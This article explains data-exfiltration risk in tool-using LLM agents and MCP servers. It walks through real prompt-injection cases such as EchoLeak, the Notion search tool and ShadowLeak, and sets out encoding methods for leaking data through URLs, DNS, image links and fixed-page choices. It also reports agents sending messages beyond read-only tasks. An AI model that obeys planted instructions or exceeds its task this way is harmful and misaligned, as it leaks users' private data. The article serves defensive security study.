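# Data exfiltration risks from internet access and MCP servers in LLM agents

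## Agents, tools and the three conditions for data theft

Data exfiltration is the movement of private data to someone who should not have it. In computer security the term usually means theft, but here it also covers accidental leaks. Large language models became a route for exfiltration when developers connected them to tools, which are programs that search a mailbox, open files, fetch web pages or post messages. A model that only returns plain text in a chat window can do little with a secret except show it to the user, but tools let a model read a confidential file and then send part of it to a stranger's server.

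### The agent loop

A model that works with tools in this way is an agent. The software developer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of the word from Twitter users before settling on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025).

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". The software carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can involve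 hundreds of calls.

A model's context is everything it receives at one moment. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt followed by the latest results, and this history carries over when the user makes another request. Unless the software has condensed the history to save room, text that the agent fetched at its second step is still in the context at its fortieth, when the model chooses what to send and where.

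Egress is any data that leaves the agent's environment for another system. Sending an email is egress, and so is fetching a web page, because the request itself carries text to the server. The user may not notice any of this. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) had an agent summarise a malicious web page in 480 runs. The agent sent out private data from its context about 89% of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The model was small and the test placed the secrets directly in its context, so the 89% figure is no guide to a current commercial product. The 95% figure deserves more attention, because checking the answer cannot detect leaked data that doesn't appear in it.

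Agents now get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software, which Anthropic introduced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. A developer connects a service such as Slack, Google Drive or GitHub to a program called an MCP server, and any application that supports the protocol can then offer that server's tools to its model.

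### Why planted instructions work

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The name dates from 2022 and alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection understates the problem, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. A language model receives instructions and input together as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next token. In David C's example, a recruiter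 asks a model to score a CV, and the same sequence contains a line the candidate has hidden in the CV telling the model to approve it.

Developers label the parts of that stream to show which come from the system's maker, which from the user and which from a tool, and they train the model to give each a different weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these labels affect the internal activity of four open models. They put identical passages of web text under each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from that activity. Because the text was the same every time, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the model. They then labelled real user messages as tool output, as happens to a command in a web page when an agent reads it. On average the classifier still put the probability of "user"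 at between 76% and 88%, depending on the model, and that of "tool" at no more than 20%, which showed that the way the text sounded had far outweighed its label.

This affected the models' behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the success rate rose from 2% for those that registered as least like the user's words to 70% for those that registered as most like them. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and it is an open question whether the largest models distinguish the labels any better.

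Even perfect labels would not solve the problem, because honest content often contains requests and claims that an agent should act on. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should take the approval into account if it is real, but it cannot tell a real approval from an attacker's false claim when it has to act. Rejecting all such claims would block real approvals, and accepting them all would let forged ones through. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their argument depends on the agent's lack of evidence. An agent that could look up the approval in the finance system would be better able to judge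 the claim, but many claims that arrive by email have no such record to check.

Attacks often fail. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command to upload a secrets file in a web page, all but one of the models they tested obeyed it at most 2% of the time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to get secrets out of ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. The attacks that work best now resemble a con artist's pretexts more than commands. One from 2025, written as an ordinary office email, worked half the time in testing. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Even at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who sends 300 emails can expect about three to work.

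### The lethal trifecta

If nobody can count on the model to refuse, it matters a great deal what a fooled agent is able to do. For theft of data, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the problem on 16 June 2025 to a combination of three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, which means any route by which text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model;
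- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it away. "Easily" is too strong for crude attacks on recent models, but in the weeks before he wrote, researchers had demonstrated such thefts against Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's official MCP server. He also listed fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

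However, a vendor can only prevent data leaks through its own product. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and the user may be the only person able to notice that a combination is dangerous. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 MCP servers in the directory for its Claude models. A single server can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's server could read public issues, which anyone can file, as well as private code repositories, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

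### An invented case

Suppose Maria runs purchasing for a small manufacturer, and her AI assistant can read her email, search the company's files and send messages. She asks it to go through her inbox and deal with anything routine. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against such broad requests because they make it easier for hidden instructions to mislead the model.

One of the new emails is from someone posing as a supplier. Most of it concerns delivery dates, but one paragraph, addressed to any software processing the mail, asks for the current contract prices to be sent to a certain address for checking. The assistant's first tool call fetches the inbox, which puts this untrusted paragraph into the context alongside Maria's request. If the assistant treats the paragraph as part of its task, it searches the company's files, which brings private data into the context. Its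 next call uses the external channel to send the prices to the impostor. The assistant then tells Maria that it has answered four routine messages. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into a computer, and the assistant had permission to make every call.

If the assistant has a public enquiries inbox instead of Maria's mailbox, and no access to the company's files, it has no private data. The impostor might still get it to send a message, even an embarrassing one, but the message couldn't contain contract prices. Disconnecting the files but leaving Maria's mailbox connected would not be enough, because her mailbox is also private data, full of quotations, password resets and letters from colleagues.

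Another option is to keep the assistant's access to files and its ability to send messages but cut off untrusted content, so that it reads only what Maria and her colleagues have written. The impostor then has no way to steer it. This is hard to maintain, because if a colleague saves a supplier's brochure to the shared folder, the assistant can read an outsider's text again.

Without external communication, the assistant may still be deceived by the paragraph, find the contract and copy out every price, but the copy will only reach Maria's screen. The difficulty is finding every way the assistant can send data out. Willison calls the ways a tool might do this "almost limitless" and mentions requests to web services, loading an image and links for the user to click. Even with its message-sending tool deleted, the assistant could leak data if it could still display images from the web.

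Each of these changes also stops Maria's assistant from doing something she wanted, whether that is consulting the contracts, reading her suppliers' mail or replying to it. This largely explains why people keep building agents with all three capabilities.

### The confused deputy

The assistant is an example of what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to misuse it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the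 compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler got its authority from both its operators and whoever was running it, and could not indicate which it was using for a particular write. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when the operators added the permission. Similarly, an assistant that searches files and sends messages may be safe from outsiders until somebody connects an inbox, even if nothing else about it changes.

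Hardy's remedy was the capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to hand over a key to the file it should go to, and no customer held a key to the bills. Capabilities work when a program can keep one party's requests apart from another's. Lan and colleagues observe that in an agent, the doubt is about what the user intended. Maria asked the agent to deal with her mail. The model has to interpret whether that includes sending prices to a correspondent, and the impostor's paragraph is part of the text it interprets.

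This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and trusts fixed limits outside the model more than attempts to keep malicious text away from it. One such limit is to lower an agent's privileges to those of any party whose text it is processing. Maria's assistant could not then open a contract while handling the impostor's email.

### What the three conditions leave out

The trifecta describes data theft by an outsider. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* that it "only covers the risk of data exfiltration". Text planted by an attacker might also lead an agent to delete files or approve an invoice. Willison welcomed a broader scheme from Meta, the Agents Rule of Two, which treats changing a system's state as seriously as communicating externally.

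Some leaks need no attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that even a cooperative agent can carry a sensitive value from one tool to another. Suppose a genuine supplier asks Maria why it lost a bid, and the assistant, trying to answer fully, quotes the winner's price. This leak requires only private data and a way to send it out. This general kind of overreach is easy to produce. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave LLaMA-3.3-70B read-only tasks, such as summarising pending mail, and a tool for sending messages. It sent a message anyway in 49.8% of cases where the email made no false claim of authority, and in 54.0% where it did. The false claim made little difference because the model often exceeded the user's request without it.

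A malicious tool can steal data without the model's cooperation. *AgentTrap* (2026), a benchmark of third-party add-on "skills" for agents, includes helper programs that perform the visible task while also reading secrets or sending data. If Maria installed a currency converter like this, it could copy any files it could reach each time the assistant ran it, while still returning a correctly converted price to the assistant.

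## How an outbound request carries data away

Maria's assistant could leak a contract price by opening a web page, even without a tool for sending messages, because whoever controls the wording of the request can put the price in the address. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so an attacker who runs the website can read the price in the log. The page doesn't have to exist, because the log includes the request even if the server replies with an error.

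"Read-only" is therefore a misleading label for a web tool. Web software uses GET requests to fetch something and POST requests to submit something, such as a form. Limiting an agent to GET stops it from changing much on a well-built site, but as dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie*, the address in a GET request still carries information out.

*Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, found one agent whose built-in fetch tool ran without the user's approval. By default, that agent's context included details of the user's system and the contents of any open files. An attacker who could steer the agent could make it send all of this out. A separate flaw let the agent read other files on the user's machine, so an attacker could take those too.

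### The parts of a request

A web address begins with a host name, which identifies the server. The owner of a domain can put any prefix, called a subdomain, in front of it. The path follows the host name and identifies a page on that server. Some addresses also have a query, which is a list of named values such as search terms. According to Microsoft (2025), an attacker can have a model put a user's data in the subdomain, the path or the query values, encoded so that the address is valid. A filter that removes only queries gives almost no protection, because the attacker runs the server and can make it accept any path.

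A request also has headers, which are lines describing the software making it, such as the browser type, the preferred language and any cookies. A simple fetch tool usually fills these in and lets the model choose only the address. An agent that can run commands or write code can set the headers to any value. It can also fill the body of the request, which holds submitted forms or uploaded files and can be many megabytes in size.

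Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent exfiltration. Encryption hides the path, query, headers and body from anyone between the agent and the server, but the attacker receives them at the server, which decrypts them. It can also help the attacker, because the company's network monitor may see only the host name.

Data can also leave before the connection begins. To find the numerical address for a host name, a computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks names up. If the resolver has no stored answer, it forwards the query to the domain's name server, which the attacker runs if the domain is theirs. A secret written into a subdomain therefore reaches the attacker even if a firewall then blocks the connection. A name can have at most 253 characters, with at most 63 between dots, so a lookup carries less data than a web request, but enough for a password.

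### How much fits

The most valuable secrets are often short. A 256-bit encryption key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal and fits easily in one address.

A long document has to be split across several requests. The HTTP standard recommends that software accept URLs of at least 8,000 bytes, but an attacker might use much shorter ones to avoid notice. At about 1,500 bytes of data per request, a document of 100,000 bytes (some 16,000 words of plain text) takes 67 requests. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one task, so the number of requests alone may not stand out.

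Letting the agent open only pages from a fixed list, instead of composing its own addresses, reduces how much data a request can carry. But an attacker who can see which pages the agent opens can still get data out by assigning a meaning to each page in the planted instructions. A choice among N pages reveals log₂ N bits, so with 1,024 pages each request reveals 10 bits, and a 128-bit key takes 13 requests.

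| What the agent controls | Bits per request | Requests for a 128-bit key | Requests for a 100,000-byte document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, about 1,500 bytes | 12,000 | 1 | 67 |
| Choice among 1,024 fixed pages | 10 | 13 | 80,000 |
| Choice among 36 fixed pages | about 5.2 | 25 | about 155,000 |
| Choice between 2 fixed pages | 1 | 128 | 800,000 |

A list of 1,024 pages cuts the rate by a factor of 1,200. This makes stealing a long document impractical, but it does little to protect a key, a customer's name or the figure in a sealed bid. Real attacks would be slower, because these numbers hold only if the agent applies the code without mistakes and the attacker sees every request in order.

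Microsoft describes covert channels in which an outsider can observe some effect of a tool call, so whether the agent makes the call reveals one bit. An attacker may therefore not need the agent to choose between pages.

### Requests that do not look like sending

Many chat applications let a model format its replies in Markdown, which can embed an image by giving its web address. The user's browser loads the image automatically when it displays the reply. If the model has written an address that points to an attacker's server and contains private data, the browser sends the data there when it requests the image. Sending the data this way requires no tool call, so a record of the model's tool calls won't show it.

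The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, Microsoft blocked it in Bing Chat that May, while OpenAI showed little interest in fixing it and added its first protection in December. Dozens of products have since had the same flaw.

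A link in the reply works the same way, except that the user has to click it. But when someone posts a link in Slack, Discord or Telegram, the app fetches the page to show its title and a thumbnail. If an agent posts the link, this preview sends the data before anyone clicks. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an agent controlled through messaging apps, was exposed in its default Telegram configuration. Turning off previews in OpenClaw's settings stopped the leak. Slack gives developers a similar option for the messages their apps post, as Willison (2024) noted, but developers have to know about the danger.

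Redirects are a problem for defences based on trusted sites. A redirect is a server's instruction to go to another address, and many reputable websites offer them, so a link can begin at a trusted domain and end at an attacker's. The security company Tenable found this gap in url_safe, OpenAI's original check on links in ChatGPT's replies. Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains that the check always accepted Bing's domain, and that Bing's search results use tracking links that redirect to the listed site. The researchers couldn't alter those links to hold data, so they used the fixed-list method. They got Bing to index one page for each letter of the alphabet, then had ChatGPT spell out private information by choosing among the 26 links.

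Which computer makes the request also affects whether a company can detect the leak. *ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, describes a flaw in which ChatGPT read a malicious email in a connected Gmail account and sent private data out from OpenAI's servers. The data never passed through the user's device, so a company watching its own network had nothing to detect. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

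### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the startup Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The attack, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, had to get past several defences. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how each one failed.

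Microsoft used a classifier to keep prompt injections from reaching the model. The researchers' email got past the classifier because it read like instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot searches for material relevant to each question, so the researchers wrote a long email that touched on many routine office subjects. A question about any of them could bring part of the email into Copilot's context. The planted text told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image.

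Copilot also removed outside links from its replies, but the filter missed links written in a less common format. The last obstacle was the page's content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load images. The list included Microsoft's own domains but not the attacker's server. However, one Teams service would fetch content from any address on request. The browser sent a request containing the stolen data to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

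Ravia calls this a zero-click attack. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though she did have to ask Copilot a question that happened to retrieve the email. The attack could steal anything in Copilot's context at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the documents retrieved to answer her, but not her whole mailbox at once.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft first tried to fix it in April, but further problems were found in May. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, thought five months was very long and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty. Aim Labs published its findings in June, after the fix. Microsoft said that it had updated its products, that customers needed to do nothing and that the flaw had affected none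 of them. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack.

In July 2025 Microsoft said it generally prefers what it calls deterministic defences, which block a route for data whatever the model does, to classifiers, which only make an attack less likely to succeed. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* gives a good reason for this preference: an instruction can be phrased in endless ways, but a product can make requests in only a limited number of ways. Controls on outgoing requests can still fail, as both the link filter and the image policy did in EchoLeak. The filter recognised only some forms of link, and the policy checked only the first server to receive the request, not where that server would send it next.

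### Notion 3.0's search tool

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Notion, an application for shared notes and databases, added AI agents that can work through a user's documents. Almost immediately, the security company CodeIntegrity demonstrated that an attacker could use the agents' web search tool to steal data.

The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes the demonstration, in which a user uploaded a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report and asked for a summary. The PDF also contained white text on a white background, which a person couldn't see but the model could read. According to Schneier, in *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft*, this text contained instructions to collect clients' names and revenue figures from a confidential list, add them to a web address and enter that address as a search. It also described the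 attacker's server as an internal company system. The agent complied, although it was running on Claude Sonnet 4, a capable model at the time.

A web search doesn't normally reveal anything to an attacker, since the query goes to the search company. Notion's tool, however, also accepted a full web address in place of search terms and contacted the server at that address. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses, which would have blocked the method CodeIntegrity used. An agent that opens pages from the search results could still leak a little data through its choice of page.

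Notion responded on 22 September, saying that it had improved its detection of planted instructions, including those in attachments, and that users would now have to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opened it. Administrators could also turn off the agents' web access. The approval rule for model-generated links is more valuable than the improved detection because it applies even when the detector misses an attack. Notion now describes the rule more narrowly on its help page, as approval for "any suspicious links", so the protection depends more on judging which links are suspicious. Notion also lists controls there for restricting which addresses agents can reach, and warns that "no system offers perfect protection against all attacks".

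User approval prevents a leak only if no data is sent before the user answers. In a later test, PromptArmor hid instructions in a job applicant's CV and got Notion AI to leak a confidential hiring document. Notion warned the user about an untrusted address and asked for permission, but by then the AI had made its edits and the data had been sent. Notion closed PromptArmor's report as "Not Applicable".

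### OpenAI's check on addresses

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to an address it had been given. Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each character and having ChatGPT open them in the order that spelled out the data. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the company reported the method on 26 September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that the fix allowed ChatGPT to open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a public index or came from the user.

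OpenAI described its general version of this rule, which it calls Safe Url, in January 2026. An OpenAI crawler explores the public web as a search engine does, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, and records the addresses it finds. Before an agent automatically opens an address, the software checks for that exact address in the crawler's records. If it is there, the agent can open it. If not, the software either tells the agent to look elsewhere or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

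An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain something Maria told her assistant this morning. An address with one of her contract prices in it will almost certainly be missing from the records, whichever domain it uses. The check would therefore catch the kind of address that EchoLeak and the Notion attack relied on. It also works against redirect services that take their destination from the address, because adding a secret to that destination changes the address so that it no longer matches the records.

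The check does not stop an agent from choosing among addresses that are already public. An attacker needs a site whose server logs they can read and whose pages the crawler has recorded, which can be an ordinary blog. Rehberger observes that a larger site probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for every letter and digit, and that an attacker could go on to build a vocabulary of thousands. With 36 pages, sending a 128-bit key takes at least 25 requests. OpenAI also acknowledges this gap in its technical paper on the check.

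A similar attack worked against Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Claude's fetch tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that appeared in pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links in fetched pages. He built a website whose pages offered links for each letter, and Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer by following them. Anthropic said it had already found the problem, and it stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. OpenAI's rule is stricter than Claude's was because every page the attacker uses must already be in the index, but an attacker can meet that condition with a fixed set of pages.

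Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from requesting the same address twice in a session. This would disrupt a code with one page per letter, since most longer words and names repeat a letter. It would help much less against a site with many pages. Choosing 13 different pages in order from 1,024 conveys about 129.9 bits, compared with 130 if repeats are allowed, so a 128-bit key would still take 13 requests. Limiting the number of pages an agent may open from one unfamiliar site would reduce the leak more directly, but it would also hinder legitimate research.

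The warning also has weaknesses. OpenAI notes that frequent alerts can train people to click through them, which is one of its arguments against short lists of trusted sites. Its check will still produce some false alarms, because a harmless page may be too new or too obscure for the crawler to have recorded. The user then has to judge an address that may contain encoded data. OpenAI later wrote, in March 2026, that the software shows the user the information it would transmit, which is a better basis for a decision than a long string of characters.

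The check also has to run wherever a product makes a request. Rehberger found that OpenAI's earlier check was missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS, and expects that some developers at OpenAI may not know to use the new one. By March 2026 OpenAI was applying the new check to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. OpenAI promises only that the check will prevent an agent from quietly leaking data through the address it fetches. An agent could still post a private figure in a public comment at an address that has been in the index for years.

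## How MCP joins private data to outside services

Checking web addresses doesn't stop an agent from sending data through its other tools, many of which now come from MCP servers. These servers can't read one another's data directly, but the model's context holds data from all of them, and the model can copy any of that data into a request to any server.

### One session, step by step

Suppose Maria's assistant has tools from three MCP servers. The first can search her email but not send any, the second searches the company's files, and the third, which belongs to a freight company, quotes shipping costs. Maria asks for a shipping quote for an order that a supplier described in an email on Friday.

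The application the user types into is the host. It keeps the conversation, passes it to the model and creates a separate component, called a client, to connect to each server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers.

Before the host can use the email server, Maria logs in and her company's login service issues an access token, a temporary key that the client attaches to every request. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to specify which server the token is for, and requires a server to reject a token meant for a different one. The file server is a program on Maria's own computer. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, local servers run with the same privileges as the application that starts them,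 so this one can open any file that Maria can unless someone restricts it. The freight server gives prices to anyone without a login, which MCP permits because authorization is optional.

Each client then requests its server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema specifying the inputs the tool accepts. The host adds these to the context so that the model can call the tools. This is the first text from the servers to enter the context, and whoever runs a server can write anything in it, including hidden instructions to the model (an attack called tool poisoning).

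The model chooses the email search tool and writes its inputs, in this case the supplier's name and a date. The client sends them to the email server. Anything the model has written in the inputs leaves the host at this point, though here it goes to a server that already has access to the mailbox.

The email server has to fetch the message from the company that stores Maria's mail. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the client, so the server uses a separate token that the mail company accepts. The mail company receives a valid request made with Maria's authority and can't tell whether her words or a stranger's led the model to make it.

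The host receives the message and adds it to the context, which now contains an outsider's text alongside Maria's request. The supplier wrote that the dimensions are in the contract, so the model calls the file server, which opens the contract with Maria's permissions and returns it. The contract contains the price as well as the dimensions.

Finally the model calls the freight tool, which needs a weight, a size and a destination but also accepts a free-text note about the goods. The model might put the contract price in the note, either because the email contained a planted instruction or because the model inferred that the price would help with customs paperwork. The client would then send the price to the freight company. This would not violate the maintainers' principle, because the company would have no access to Maria's mail or files and its server would never read the conversation.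 The price would leak because the model can read everything in the context and send data to every server.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients show the user what the model has written for a tool before sending it, to guard against deliberate and accidental leaks. The specification says "should", which marks a recommendation, rather than "must", which marks a requirement. A client can therefore conform to the specification and still send the price without showing it to Maria.

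### Why the risk belongs to the session

A session here means one conversation and the tools available in it. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) argue in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, that risk is a property of the session, not of any single server. In their example, whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what else the agent can do. The same is true of Maria's freight server, because its free-text note can't leak confidential information in a session with no private data.

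A session meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta if each condition is true of at least one of its tools, so reviewing servers separately can't establish whether a session meets them all. Reviewing the servers in Anthropic's directory one at a time would take about 950 reviews, but reviewing their combinations would mean covering about 450,000 pairs and 142 million sets of three. Users also add servers from outside the directory.

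Nobody needs to test all of those combinations, because three facts about each tool would be enough: whether it can return private data, whether it can return text that an outsider wrote, and whether it can send data to an outsider. With these facts, the host could check each new session instantly. It could also account for what has happened so far, since Maria's freight tool could not have leaked the contract price before the model opened the contract.

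Companies often don't know which MCP servers their staff have connected. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of those servers were missing from the company's inventory. The paper also cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something in the world, rather than only reading or computing, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. The figures don't show how many of those sessions also contained private data and untrusted text, but more of them could now act on whatever the model read.

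### A calendar event and a code-execution tool

The best-known example of a dangerous combination comes from *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published in February 2026 by the browser security company LayerX. Claude Desktop extensions are MCP servers that users can install with one click. LayerX connected Claude to Google Calendar and to an extension that could run commands on the computer, then asked it to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contained plain instructions to download code and run it. Claude passed the instructions to the command extension, which ran the code without asking for confirmation.

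LayerX's demonstration ended there, but the attacker's code could also have read files and stored passwords and sent them anywhere, because the extensions ran outside any sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach). LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the attack works only on someone who has deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommends the same caution with MCP servers as with any third-party software.

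This is a fair description of the conditions for the attack, but the comparison with ordinary software is incomplete. People who are cautious about a program usually ask whether its author is trustworthy. Here neither server was malicious, and both did what their authors intended. The user had agreed to let Claude read a calendar and run commands, but may never have considered that together these permissions let anyone who could add an event to the calendar run commands too.

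LayerX concluded that people should not use MCP connectors on systems where security matters. Hungerford and colleagues mostly blame the code-execution tool. They argue that a single planted instruction can make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether the tool came through MCP or was built into the host. MCP makes such a chain easy to assemble.

They are right about this case. A command tool can both read private files and send them out, so it meets two of the three conditions by itself, and almost any source of outside text supplies the third. An agent with a built-in command tool and a web page to read would be just as exposed without an MCP server. But their argument doesn't show that MCP adds no risk in other cases. Maria's assistant couldn't run code, yet it could still leak a price through an ordinary freight enquiry, because MCP had made it easy to connect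 an outside company's tool to a session that contained her contracts.

### Tool annotations

An MCP server can attach labels, called annotations, to its tools. Besides a display title, there are four, each a yes-or-no hint about how the tool behaves. They have been part of the specification since March 2025.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
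| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True |

The defaults are deliberately pessimistic, so a host should assume that a tool without labels can change or destroy things, do further damage if called twice, and reach the outside world. Hungerford and colleagues report that many servers omit the labels and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

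Each server writes the annotations for its own tools, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Most clients trust a server simply because the user has installed it.

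Clients most often use the labels to decide when to ask the user for approval. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor asks for confirmation before running any tool that isn't marked read-only, and runs the others without asking. This rule helps prevent accidental deletions but is poor at preventing leaks, because a developer can honestly mark a web-fetching tool read-only. A client following the rule would then, without asking the user, let the tool request an address containing a secret.

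### Reading from outside and sending outside

The openWorldHint annotation is the most relevant to exfiltration. Dumbris objects that it combines two different risks, taking in untrusted text and sending data out. The table applies the labels to four tools that Maria's assistant might have, all run by online services.

| Tool | readOnlyHint | openWorldHint | Returns private data | Returns outsiders' text | Can send data to an outsider |
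|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search contracts written by staff | True | True | Yes | No | No |
| Search the inbox | True | True | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fetch a web page | True | True | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send an email | False | True | No | No | Yes |

The first three tools have identical labels but carry different combinations of risk. A host that relied only on the labels couldn't detect that adding the web tool to the other two completes the trifecta. It could block every open-world tool once the session contained private data, but that would also block further searches of the contracts.

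The definition is loose enough that the contract search could arguably be marked as closed, because it reaches only the company's own records. Hungerford and colleagues note that "external" might mean anything beyond the corporate network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. According to Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, the company, which makes software for sales teams, marks all its MCP tools as open-world because they all contact its own servers. The label is then accurate but can't help a host tell one Outreach tool from another. Even a consistent definition would leave private data without a label, since none of the four hints covers it.

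Dumbris describes a March 2026 proposal for two new labels that would fill these gaps. The sensitiveHint label would mark tools that return confidential data, and egressHint would mark tools that can send data out. With openWorldHint kept for untrusted text, a host would have the three facts it needs.

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have made a more ambitious proposal, Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) 1913. According to a summary in the discussion of the Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, it would label individual results as well as tools. This suits a tool such as file search better, since it may return a contract on one call and the canteen menu on the next. The labels would then follow the data through the session. In Dumbris's account of the rules, a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall, which is cautious but would burden long tasks. Once Maria's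 assistant had opened one contract, the host would have to treat every later message as a possible leak, even those unrelated to the contract.

None of these labels is part of MCP yet. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a group in April 2026 to consider them, lists SEP-1913 as a draft. The group can only make recommendations, and its open questions include whether results should have annotations at all. The July 2026 revision of the specification added no new annotations, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Experimental code for SEP-1913, submitted to the group by kapil8811 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, would let a server declare where a tool's inputs and outputs go, and so would cover egress.

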